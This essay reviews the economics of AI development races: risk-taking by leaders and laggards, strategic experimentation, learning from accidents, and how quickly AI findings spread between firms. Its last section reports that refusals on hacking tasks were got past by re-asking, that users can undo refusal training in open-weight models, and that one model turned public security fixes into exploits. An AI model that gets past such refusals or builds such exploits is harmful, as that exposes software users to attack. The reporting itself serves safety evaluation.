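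Cabral warns that the result depends on there being only two firms. He compares the race to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can copy the other boat, but a leader with several boats behind it has no such simple strategy. Leading AI firms have several rivals behind them. A rich incumbent can partly get around this by running several small projects alongside its main one, although a small team may fail where a committed rival succeeds. If the leader keeps its safe project and adds a copy of the laggard's project that works only half the time when the original works, its chance of winning rises from 5/6 to 11/12, so even an unreliable copy may be worth funding if it costs little.

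All of these models cover technical risk but leave out accidents. Suppose, as before, that the prize is 160 and the new product has a 0.2 probability of an accident that would cost the leader 300 and the laggard 50. Matching the laggard's long shot instead of playing safe raises the leader's chance of winning by 1/6, which is worth about 27. The product works one time in three, so the leader's expected accident cost is 1/3 × 0.2 × 300 = 20. The leader will therefore still copy the laggard, but it would play safe if an accident would cost it more than 400. For the laggard, the long shot is worth about 27 against a safe leader, and the expected accident cost is only about 3.

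The leader could avoid the 20 by doing the research and withholding the product. But if the project worked and the laggard released its version, the laggard would have 3 points and the leader would still have 2. Doing the research as insurance protects the leader's market only if the leader is prepared to release the product when the laggard does.

### When firms crowd into the same research

Society usually benefits when firms try different approaches, because only one has to work, but firms may try too few. Suppose approach A has a 40% chance of working and approach B a 20% chance, independently of A. The prize is 100, and two successful firms split it. If both firms work on A, they succeed or fail together, and each can expect 0.4 × 50 = 20. A firm that moved to B could expect only 16, so both stay on A. Yet the move would raise the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 40% to 52%.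 It would mainly benefit the firm still on A, whose expected profit would rise from 20 to 36.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove more general versions of this result and conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. The result depends on there being a disadvantage to choosing a different project, which in the example is B's lower chance of success. Without such a disadvantage, they note, both the firms and society would want projects as different as possible. This fits Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's finding that neither firms nor society care about similarity for its own sake. The bias toward similar projects also shrinks when rivals with the same product compete away their profit. If both firms would earn nothing by succeeding at A, each would gladly choose B when the other chose A.

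In *The road not taken* (2016), Igor Letina models firms that can each pursue several approaches, only one of which will work. Suppose there are ten approaches, all equally likely to work, and the prize is 160. An approach is then worth 16 to a firm that pursues it alone and 8 to each of two firms that share it. Two entrants will both pursue any approach that costs less than 8, and only one of them will pursue an approach that costs between 8 and 16. Neither will pursue one that costs more than 16, even if its benefit to customers would justify the expense. An incumbent that would lose an existing profit of 100 by succeeding has only 60 to gain, so it will pursue only approaches that cost less than 6. The range of approaches therefore depends on how much existing profit the firms would displace. More competition in the old market leaves each firm with less to lose, which should widen the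 range but also increase duplication.

Firms can also crowd into the same problem while using different methods. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems too soon. In a simple version, two teams each have an independent 50% chance of solving whichever problem they choose, and one problem is worth 100 and the other 60. If both teams work on the first, they have a 75% chance of solving it and can expect 37.5 each. A team that moved to the second could expect only 30, so neither moves, although the move would raise the total expected value from 75 to 80. The distortion depends on the second team earning more (37.5) than it adds (25), which happens because it sometimes wins a prize that the other team would have won anyway.

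Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The Direction of Innovation*, identify two reasons why firms may choose the wrong projects. Firms race to finish easy projects before rivals do, and they undervalue inventions whose later benefits will go to other firms. The second problem depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Research can end up too cautious or too radical, depending on which projects are easy and which ones rivals can build on.

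AI may itself change how ambitious research is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that combine existing ideas, where more distant combinations are less likely to work but are worth more if they do. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace the resulting product sooner. Under some conditions, automating more research tasks at first makes firms more ambitious and then, past a threshold, less so. An incumbent has more reason to innovate if a rival might do so first, as in Reinganum's race, but less if a rival will soon replace whatever it invents. Bazzichi and colleagues also show that private research is too cautious when the gain in knowledge from each innovation is below a certain level. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether AI companies are near either threshold.

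### An experiment with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

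If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further by the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split this prize. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

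The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, who chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and whether those who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often. They found no significant evidence for either. People in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with about 56% in the other two groups.

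The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 57%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a model that controlled for the player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed: players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 83%. The title therefore overstates the evidence, and even the link with the rival's behaviour may not be causal, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the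 race.

The experiment is also a poor test of the theory about long shots. Unsafe development was certain to be faster, so a player who chose it took no technical risk. The setback was closer to a hazard, but it harmed only the player who caused it. Every group faced the same competition, so the results cannot show whether having a rival made people take more risks.

A volunteer with £2 at stake has no customers, investors or colleagues to answer to, and decides in under two minutes what a company might debate for months. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) studied people closer to the real decision. They asked master's students in a programme that combined business and technology which R&D projects they would fund, though these projects were also hypothetical. The race experiment gives some reason to expect that leaders of AI companies will respond to a rival's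 risk-taking, but its percentages should not be applied to firms.

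## Who experiments first when rivals can learn from the result?

A firm that doubts a new approach can wait for a rival to try it. If the rival succeeds, the firm may be able to adopt the approach without having paid for the failures. But if every firm waits, nobody finds out whether the approach works. Economists use the term "strategic experimentation" for situations in which several firms decide whether to try an uncertain option and each learns from the others' results.

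### The two-armed bandit

The usual model is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. One arm pays a known amount. The other either pays more on average or pays nothing, and a player can find out which only by giving up the safe payment to pull it. For an AI firm, the safe arm is work on its current language model, and the uncertain arm is a new paradigm.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models several firms that face this choice together. The uncertain approach is either good for every firm or worthless for every firm. If it is good, it pays out at random times, and the first payout proves it. Every firm sees what the others try and what they find, so they all assign the same probability p to the approach being good.

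Suppose the safe option earns s = 1 a year and a good new approach would earn g = 3. A firm working full time on a good approach succeeds at a rate of λ = 0.2 a year, so its first success takes five years on average. The firm discounts future income at a rate of r = 0.1, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today.

Each year without a success makes the approach look worse. If p starts at 0.5, five years of failure by one firm lower it to about 0.27. A firm that cared only about current income would have stopped when p reached one third, where gp equals s. A patient firm continues longer, because a success would raise its income permanently.

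Keller and colleagues work out where the patient firm should stop. Trying the new approach costs it s − gp a year in lost income. The first success arrives at a rate of λp and is worth (g − s)/r, the value today of earning g instead of s for ever. The firm stops when the cost equals the benefit:

s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

If μ stands for r/λ, solving for p gives the lone firm's cutoff:

p* = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs]

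Here μ is 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. The firm keeps trying until the odds are six to one against the approach.

If N firms cooperate, a success by any of them benefits all of them, so the right-hand side of the first equation becomes N times as large. The cutoff falls to:

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

For four firms this is 0.5/9.5, or about 0.05. They would go on until the odds were eighteen to one against.

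### Why independent firms give up too early

Suppose four firms don't cooperate and p has fallen to 0.10. Another year of research would cost a firm 0.7 in lost income and bring it an expected benefit of 0.4, so it stops. The research would also bring each of the other three 0.4, for a total of 1.6 across all four, but the firm that pays for it doesn't collect their share. Because of this free-riding, all four stop once p falls to 0.14, the same point at which a single firm would stop.

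| Starting from p = 0.5 | One firm, or four independent firms | Four cooperating firms |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at which research stops | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Total research without a success | 9.0 firm-years | 14.5 firm-years |
| Chance of missing a good approach | 17% | 6% |

Adding independent firms therefore adds no research in total, and it can slow the research down. In the equilibrium where all four firms behave alike, they work full time on the new approach only while p is above about 0.31. Below that, each divides its effort and hopes the others will do more. At p = 0.20, a lone firm would still work full time on the new approach, but each of the four would give it only about 3% of its effort. Together they would do about an eighth of the research that one firm would do alone.

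Firms can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which one firm experiments while another watches, and then they swap. With a finite number of swaps, these equilibria produce the same total amount of research, but faster.

Threats might also reduce free-riding, but the firms in this model cannot use them because they respond only to the current belief about the approach and not to who did the work. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) studies firms that can punish a shirker by stopping their own research. If news about the approach arrives gradually, this threat can eliminate free-riding. It works much less well if a single success proves that the approach works, because every firm would then want to adopt it and none would carry out the punishment. The paper also mentions a laboratory test by Hoelzemann and Klein, in which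 people tended to take turns and did not reach the best cooperative outcome.

### The encouragement effect

Rivals can also make a firm more willing to experiment. Bolton and Harris (1999) pointed out in *Strategic Experimentation* that a firm may do more research now to get its rivals to do useful research sooner, which they called the encouragement effect.

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) gives two conditions for this effect. The pioneer's work must make rivals more likely to return to the approach, and their later work must still be useful to the pioneer. The second condition fails in the example above because a firm that has had a success knows the approach is good and has nothing more to learn from others. The effect returns if a success suggests, but doesn't prove, that the approach is good.

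AI research probably fits this second case better. If a small model that reasons latently beats a small model that reasons in text, its developers still don't know whether the advantage will hold in a model a thousand times larger. They would benefit if other laboratories tested the idea at other sizes. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) describes a related feedback loop. Spillovers, the benefits of one firm's research to others who didn't pay for it, speed up the creation of knowledge. The prospect of better innovations later then gives every firm more reason to explore. Li finds that this can reduce free-riding substantially.

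The encouragement effect need not eliminate free-riding, however. Keller and Rady (2015) report in *Breakdowns* that free-riding is still the stronger of the two effects in Bolton and Harris's equilibrium.

### What changes when the discoverer takes customers

These models leave out competition for customers, which is important in the AI industry. In the models, a firm loses nothing when a rival succeeds. But an AI company that made a new paradigm work would sell it to its competitors' customers, which makes waiting much less attractive.

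To include this in the example, where a success was worth (g − s)/r = 20 to each of the four firms, suppose that the discoverer also takes business worth D from the other three. A firm deciding whether to go on alone would then stop at 1/(7 + 0.2D). If D is 15, the cutoff falls from 0.14 to 0.10. If D is 60, the discoverer takes everything its three rivals would have gained, and the cutoff is 0.05, the same as for cooperating firms. With a larger D, the firm would go on for too long, because part of its reward would be income that its rivals already had. The problem would then be the excessive risk-taking that Dasgupta and Maskin described, rather than free-riding.

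Whether AI firms do too little or too much exploratory research therefore depends partly on how quickly rivals can copy a discovery and end the discoverer's lead. Hörner and colleagues similarly note, in discussing Besanko and Wu's work on learning and competition for customers, that firms have a reason to free-ride only if they gain overall from a rival's research.

The model also assumes that firms can see each other's failures. A successful AI product is public, but a company has little reason to announce that it spent a year on an idea that didn't work. If failures stay secret, nobody can free-ride on them, and several firms may waste money on the same failed idea. A firm that can see a rival's effort but not its results may also misread why the rival is continuing. The rival might have found something, or it might want others to think so and join in.

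### How better information can hurt an incumbent

An incumbent's researchers usually have more experience of what is likely to work. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) shows how this greater experience can help a start-up. In its model, an incumbent and a start-up race to develop an innovation that may be impossible, and the first to succeed takes everything. The two firms have the same costs, skills and potential reward, so the replacement and efficiency effects don't arise. Each begins with private evidence about whether the innovation is feasible, and the incumbent's evidence is more reliable. Each sees when the other quits, and a firm that quits cannot return.

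Suppose the innovation has an even chance of being feasible. The incumbent's evidence is right 85% of the time and the start-up's 70%, and the research is worth its cost if the chance of feasibility is above 20%. An incumbent with unfavorable evidence puts that chance at 15% and stays out. A start-up with favorable evidence initially puts it at 70%, then lowers its estimate to 29% when it sees the incumbent stay out. This is still above 20%, so the start-up goes ahead, with no competitor and about an 11% chance of success.

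The incumbent doesn't get the same advantage when its evidence is good and the start-up's is bad. The start-up sees the incumbent carry on, concludes that the incumbent's evidence must be good, and carries on as well. The incumbent could also learn from the start-up, but it would have to do unpromising research for some time before the start-up's behaviour revealed anything. Awaya and Krishna show that this isn't worth the cost.

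With these numbers, the start-up's overall chance of winning is only about two percentage points higher, because bad evidence for the incumbent and good evidence for the start-up occur together just 18% of the time. The effect disappears if firms can't see each other quit, in which case the better-informed firm earns more. As an example of a very visible exit, Awaya and Krishna cite a new kind of television screen that Sony publicly abandoned in 2009. Other firms soon dropped it as well. Entrants would learn much less if an AI company quietly moved five people off a project. The company could also restart the project later, which the model rules out.

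Unlike the firms in the bandit models, both firms in this race do too much research by society's standards, because the winner takes everything.

### Losing users while learning

Besides costing money, experiments may lose a firm customers. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two online firms that learn only from their own users. To explore, a firm must sometimes give a user a result that it expects to be worse, in case it is actually better. A "greedy" firm, which always gives the result that currently looks best, often learns badly in the long run because it never tests the alternatives.

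In theory, each firm should be greedy if every user picks the firm with the better expected service. In simulations where users judged the firms by recent performance, greedy firms often won too. The exploring firm's service got worse for a while and some users left, so it had less data to learn from than its competitor. Aridor and colleagues call this a death spiral. But when enough users chose a firm at random, a firm that explored well kept some users while it learned and eventually won most of the others.

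A head start had a similar effect. In the simulations, the firm that entered first had reason to explore more, while a late arrival often did better by being greedy. This need not contradict the earlier finding that laggards prefer long shots, because a laggard in those races could work on its long shot in private, while a late arrival here can learn nothing until it has users.

AI companies learn in both ways. Most early research on a new paradigm happens in the laboratory, where it uses chips and researchers but does not make the current product worse for customers. A firm risks losing users mainly when it releases something unfamiliar. That risk is probably smaller than in the harshest version of the theory, because customers who use several models, as those Fradkin studied did, can try a rival without leaving altogether. An incumbent with a large and loyal customer base can also test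 a new system on a few of its users first. It may be better able to explore than an entrant, even if it has less to gain from doing so.

### Learning from accidents

Firms also learn from experience whether a technology is dangerous. Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* covers this case with a reversed bandit model. The safe technology has a known cost of s a year. The new one costs nothing if it is sound, but if it is unsound it causes accidents at a rate of λ a year, each costing the firm h on average. One accident proves the new technology is unsound, and every firm returns to the safe one.

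Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft. Airbus learned from its competitor Boeing, going back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

In this model, N cooperating firms will use the new technology if the probability that it is unsound is below:

(r + Nλ)s / [(rh + Ns)λ]

Suppose, as before, that s = 1, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, and that each accident costs 15. A lone firm will use the technology if the chance that it is unsound is below 60%. Four cooperating firms will accept a chance of up to 82%. They can accept this higher risk because they learn quickly and can all stop after the first accident.

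Four independent firms fall between the two. They all use the technology fully if the chance that it is unsound is below 39%, and they make some use of it up to about 68%. So they free-ride, but they also start at odds that would deter a lone firm. Keller and Rady explain that each month without an accident makes all the firms a little more confident, so a pioneer can expect others to join in and add to what it learns. The encouragement effect therefore appears even though a single accident is enough to show that the technology is unsound.

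In the model, the firm using the technology pays for the accident. If it paid only half, a lone firm in the example would go ahead even if the chance that the technology was unsound were as high as 86%. Limited liability can have this effect on a small AI company, and so can any harm to outsiders that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

The firms also learn quickly only because unsound systems have accidents fairly often. With λ at 0.2, an unsound system has an accident about once every five firm-years, so if four firms use the technology for two years without one, the chance that it is unsound falls from 50% to 17%. If accidents happened only once in a hundred firm-years, the same record would lower that chance only to 48%. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, which may be the ones that matter most for advanced AI.

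### Wait for evidence, or use the technology to get it?

Society has to decide how fast to adopt a technology while its harms are uncertain. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice for technologies such as generative AI, which would raise productivity in many parts of the economy but might also do great damage. It finds that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up as society learns about the risks.

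Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage would be large and in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more capable system produces more, but its misuse also does more harm, so there is more reason to learn about the danger before adopting it. Firms that don't pay for all the damage won't choose the right pace themselves. A rule that treats every industry alike would help, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that it generally isn't enough.

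*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers how society learns about the harms of AI. Gans describes Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay as precautionary, with society waiting until it is more confident that adoption won't cause harm. This makes sense if evidence will arrive during the wait. If people can discover the harms only by using the technology, a delay postpones the benefits without producing any evidence about the harms.

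Whether society should use a risky technology now can depend on whether it can learn about the risk without using it. Suppose a technology would bring a net benefit of 10 a year if it is sound and a net loss of 20 a year if it is not, with an even chance of each. Using it everywhere has an expected net loss of 5 a year. If researchers will know the answer in a year whether or not anyone uses it, society should wait. But if only a year of use can reveal the answer, society should accept the expected loss of 5, because an even chance of gaining 10 a year from then on is worth about 45 at a discount rate of 10%.

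That calculation assumes that society can stop after a bad result. Suppose instead that the loss of 20 a year would continue forever once everyone had adopted the technology. The expected value of adopting it everywhere would be about −50, so society should not adopt it everywhere, even to learn from the result. Some adoption may be this hard to undo. For example, a school system that had rebuilt its teaching around chatbots might be unable to go back after finding that they harmed learning.

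A limited trial can avoid much of this conflict. If a tenth of the use would reveal the harm just as quickly, a trial of that size would risk a tenth of the loss, and in the example it would be worthwhile even if the harm were permanent. Gans notes that Acemoglu and Lensman also consider regulatory sandboxes, which allow a technology under controlled conditions, and taxes that make firms pay for the harm they cause. Trials help less if the harm appears only with widespread use, or if a single accident could be catastrophic even in a small trial.

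AI developers can learn about some hazards before release, as Anthropic did from its security tests. Other hazards, such as the effects of millions of people relying on the same system, are much harder to study in a laboratory. An incumbent with a working prototype therefore has a selfish reason to let a smaller company release its own version first. The smaller company would have the first accidents and the incumbent would learn from them, though it might lose some customers by waiting.

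## How quickly do AI research findings reach competitors?

An incumbent that lets a smaller company go first has to find out what that company learned before too many customers leave. So far, AI companies have often matched one another's products within months. But a company may match a product without obtaining the research behind it, and a company that does obtain the research may still lack the chips to use it.

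### How a finding travels

In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a paper anyone could download. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that patents do much to prevent copying in this field, because much AI research may be too abstract to patent and the field moves faster than patent examiners do. But papers leave out a good deal, because people learn partly by trial and error which data and settings work for training a large model, and they seldom write it all down.

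Such knowledge spreads when people move between organisations. Azoulay and colleagues compare AI with early genetic engineering, where the science was public but for years the technique spread mainly through apprenticeship with the pioneers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also mentions gossip between researchers at different companies. Nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge spreads through staff moves or gossip. Staff moves may favour the rich companies, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

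A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets rivals use the trained model without paying to train it. Meta did this by accident in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of its Llama model online on 3 March, about a week after the company began taking requests for access. Within a month, other developers had made versions that followed instructions better or could run on ordinary devices. By the end of the year, according to Azoulay and colleagues, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from Llama.

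A company that lacks a rival's weights can still put millions of questions to the rival's model and train its own on the answers. Developers loosely call this distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer the skills of its R1 reasoning model to smaller ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation a company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The copier gets the answers but not the method that produced them, and usually has to do its own trial-and-error training to build a strong reasoning model.

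Just learning that something works helps competitors, because a rival's success removes most of the technical risk. A manager who would not fund a project with a one-in-ten chance of success may readily fund one that a competitor has already completed. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. The team had little more than an outline of AlphaFold 2's design, though that was still more than the news alone. It published its work in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

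### From o1 to open reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a comparison based on the WeirdML benchmark, o1-preview far outperformed the best earlier models.

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. The WeirdML comparison calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. By contrast, open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February.

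DeepSeek then released an improved R1 in May 2025. It scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and o1 scored 142.8, a tie given the uncertainty in both scores. An open developer had therefore caught up with the full o1 in a little over five months, but OpenAI had already released o3, which scored 147.3. Several other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in publishing their models' weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it decided to do the same.

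Closed rivals may have learned faster than these dates suggest. Epoch AI's essay repeats hearsay that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This isn't implausible, because a company can have a method working long before it sells a product based on it.

Copying OpenAI's reasoning model o1 probably took less computation than developing it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation of o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Reasoning may be an unusually easy finding to copy, and people remember it because so many companies copied it. A discovery that one company kept secret would not appear in this history.

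### How far behind are open models?

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can tell when each was released. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since then.

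The test favors the open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. An open model could therefore probably be somewhat worse and still count. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would be six months. On a typical day the best open model was 8 points behind the best closed one, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

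Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, whose developers seem to tune them harder for these tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

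*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures a narrower ability, hacking. It reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

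| What the test measured | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Cyber ability, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models appears to have narrowed, but AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open developers will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's newer estimates, listed in *Open-weight models*, put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. UK AISI and its American counterpart found in a joint evaluation that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, performed significantly below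 the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

These figures are a rough guide to how fast findings spread. Open developers tend to have less computing power, so they would lag even if they learned everything at once. A training run alone might take three months. Four months may therefore be too long an estimate for a rich incumbent copying another company. The estimate could also be too short, because it counts from a model's release, and the developer may have had the model for some time by then. An interviewee in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, said that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release.

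### What a copier still needs

How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps (its appropriability) depends on secrecy and also on who controls the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to turn the knowledge into money. Azoulay and colleagues apply this framework, developed by the economist David Teece, to AI. The complementary assets they list are computing power, systems for serving customers, safety and governance, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback. They give the example of synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

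If rivals can quickly copy research findings but not an incumbent's chips and customer base, the incumbent loses little by waiting. Suppose a new product would earn 160 over five years, spread evenly, and a rival can copy it after four months. The incumbent has enough chips and customers to serve three quarters of the market, and an entrant can serve the rest. Ignoring the old product and the cost of research, the incumbent earns 120 if it makes the discovery and 112 if it copies the entrant. Going first is therefore worth 8, but it would be worth 48 if copying took two years. Unless the entrant can expand, it can earn at most 40, however long its lead lasts.

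There is good evidence that computing power limits firms that copy others' research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to their training computation, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computation explained roughly 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Over the period, progress shared by all developers raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computation would have, while the computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

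They also found that some developers got far more out of the same computation than others, by a factor of up to 61 among smaller models. Some know-how evidently stays within companies. But Mertens and colleagues count good data and the use of other models as teachers as part of this "secret sauce", so some of a developer's apparent advantage could have come from a rival's model. Efficiency varied almost as much within companies, with a factor of 41 between a developer's more and less efficient models. They estimated a single fixed advantage for each developer over the whole period, so their results can't show how soon others caught up.

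Whether customers stay with the incumbent is less certain. In the example, suppose a third of the incumbent's customers left for good during the four months, and the entrant grew fast enough to serve them. Copying would then bring the incumbent about 75, and going first would be worth about 45. Azoulay and colleagues note that the Llama leak did not stop customers from adopting closed models, but that was before open models could do much commercial work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Price also gives customers a reason to switch. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

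The incumbent's assets could also lose value under a new paradigm. A company with years of chatbot conversations has no obvious data advantage in building a world model that controls a robot. Azoulay and colleagues expect a few firms to dominate, but concede that the decisive assets may not exist yet and that newcomers might own them.

### Do leaks discourage research?

One firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas or hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tracked US firms over time to separate the two effects. Other factors can raise both research spending and success, so they used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research. The benefit from shared ideas was clearly larger than the harm from lost customers, and society's gross return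 on research was at least twice the firm's own.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four. At a ratio of four, research that brings society $100 brings the firm $25. If the research costs $40, the firm will turn it down even though society would gain a net $60.

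These averages cover many industries and predate large language models. If AI findings spread unusually fast, the gap could be wider, though a company with most of the chips and customers would keep more of the value than average. Leaks therefore reduce the reward for discovery most for an entrant with little besides its discovery. They also give the incumbent more reason to wait for others' findings, which is the free-riding problem in the bandit models.

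Exploratory findings may spread to competitors less than routine improvements do, at least at first. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brought lower returns to society because those firms worked more in technological niches. Every company that trains language models can immediately use a better training method, but few can immediately use a finding about an unusual paradigm. The entrant may therefore keep such a finding to itself until the approach clearly works and large companies have a reason to copy it.

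An incumbent can also learn from the companies that copy it. Epoch AI points out that large laboratories follow the academic literature and can reuse whatever open developers publish. It doubts that copying helps poorer companies much more than richer ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, yet MiniMax and Zhipu each spent more on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could simply copy what worked.

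### Publishing less

A company that fears copying can keep its results private. When Meta released its OPT language models in 2022, it published logbooks describing the training steps but withheld the largest model's weights. A year later, OpenAI told customers little about GPT-4's internals. In 2023, Stanford researchers scored ten leading models on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether the developer disclosed its data and computation. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the best model scored 54% and the median was 37%. ChinaTalk's interviewee described frontier work as "closed-door research" and attributed the secrecy to the work's growing value.

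Some companies have also become more guarded about model weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model only as a service, though according to Epoch AI it plans to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba publishes many models but keeps its best ones closed. These are policy changes at particular companies and do not measure how much less research the industry publishes overall.

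A firm's motive for withholding its work is often unclear. Azoulay and colleagues think Meta probably withheld the largest OPT model's weights to prevent misuse, but withholding weights also keeps a model from competitors. Keeping methods secret also doesn't hide a success from competitors. To hide that a model like o1 was possible, OpenAI would have had to keep it off the market and give up the revenue.

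A company can speed up its rivals' work on a hazardous paradigm without publishing any research. For example, a careful incumbent might announce a working prototype and explain that it is too dangerous to sell, which could persuade a less careful company to build one.

### Copied capabilities and lost safeguards

Safety findings can spread by the same channels. If one company publishes a good way to detect deception in a model's chain of thought, its competitors can use it too, and AISI notes that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. But many safeguards are not in the weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can apply these measures to every copy, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking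 tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Azoulay and colleagues count safety systems among the complementary assets, so competitors may well gain a capability without the safety systems that accompanied it.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have perhaps four to seven months to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Even the fixes can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

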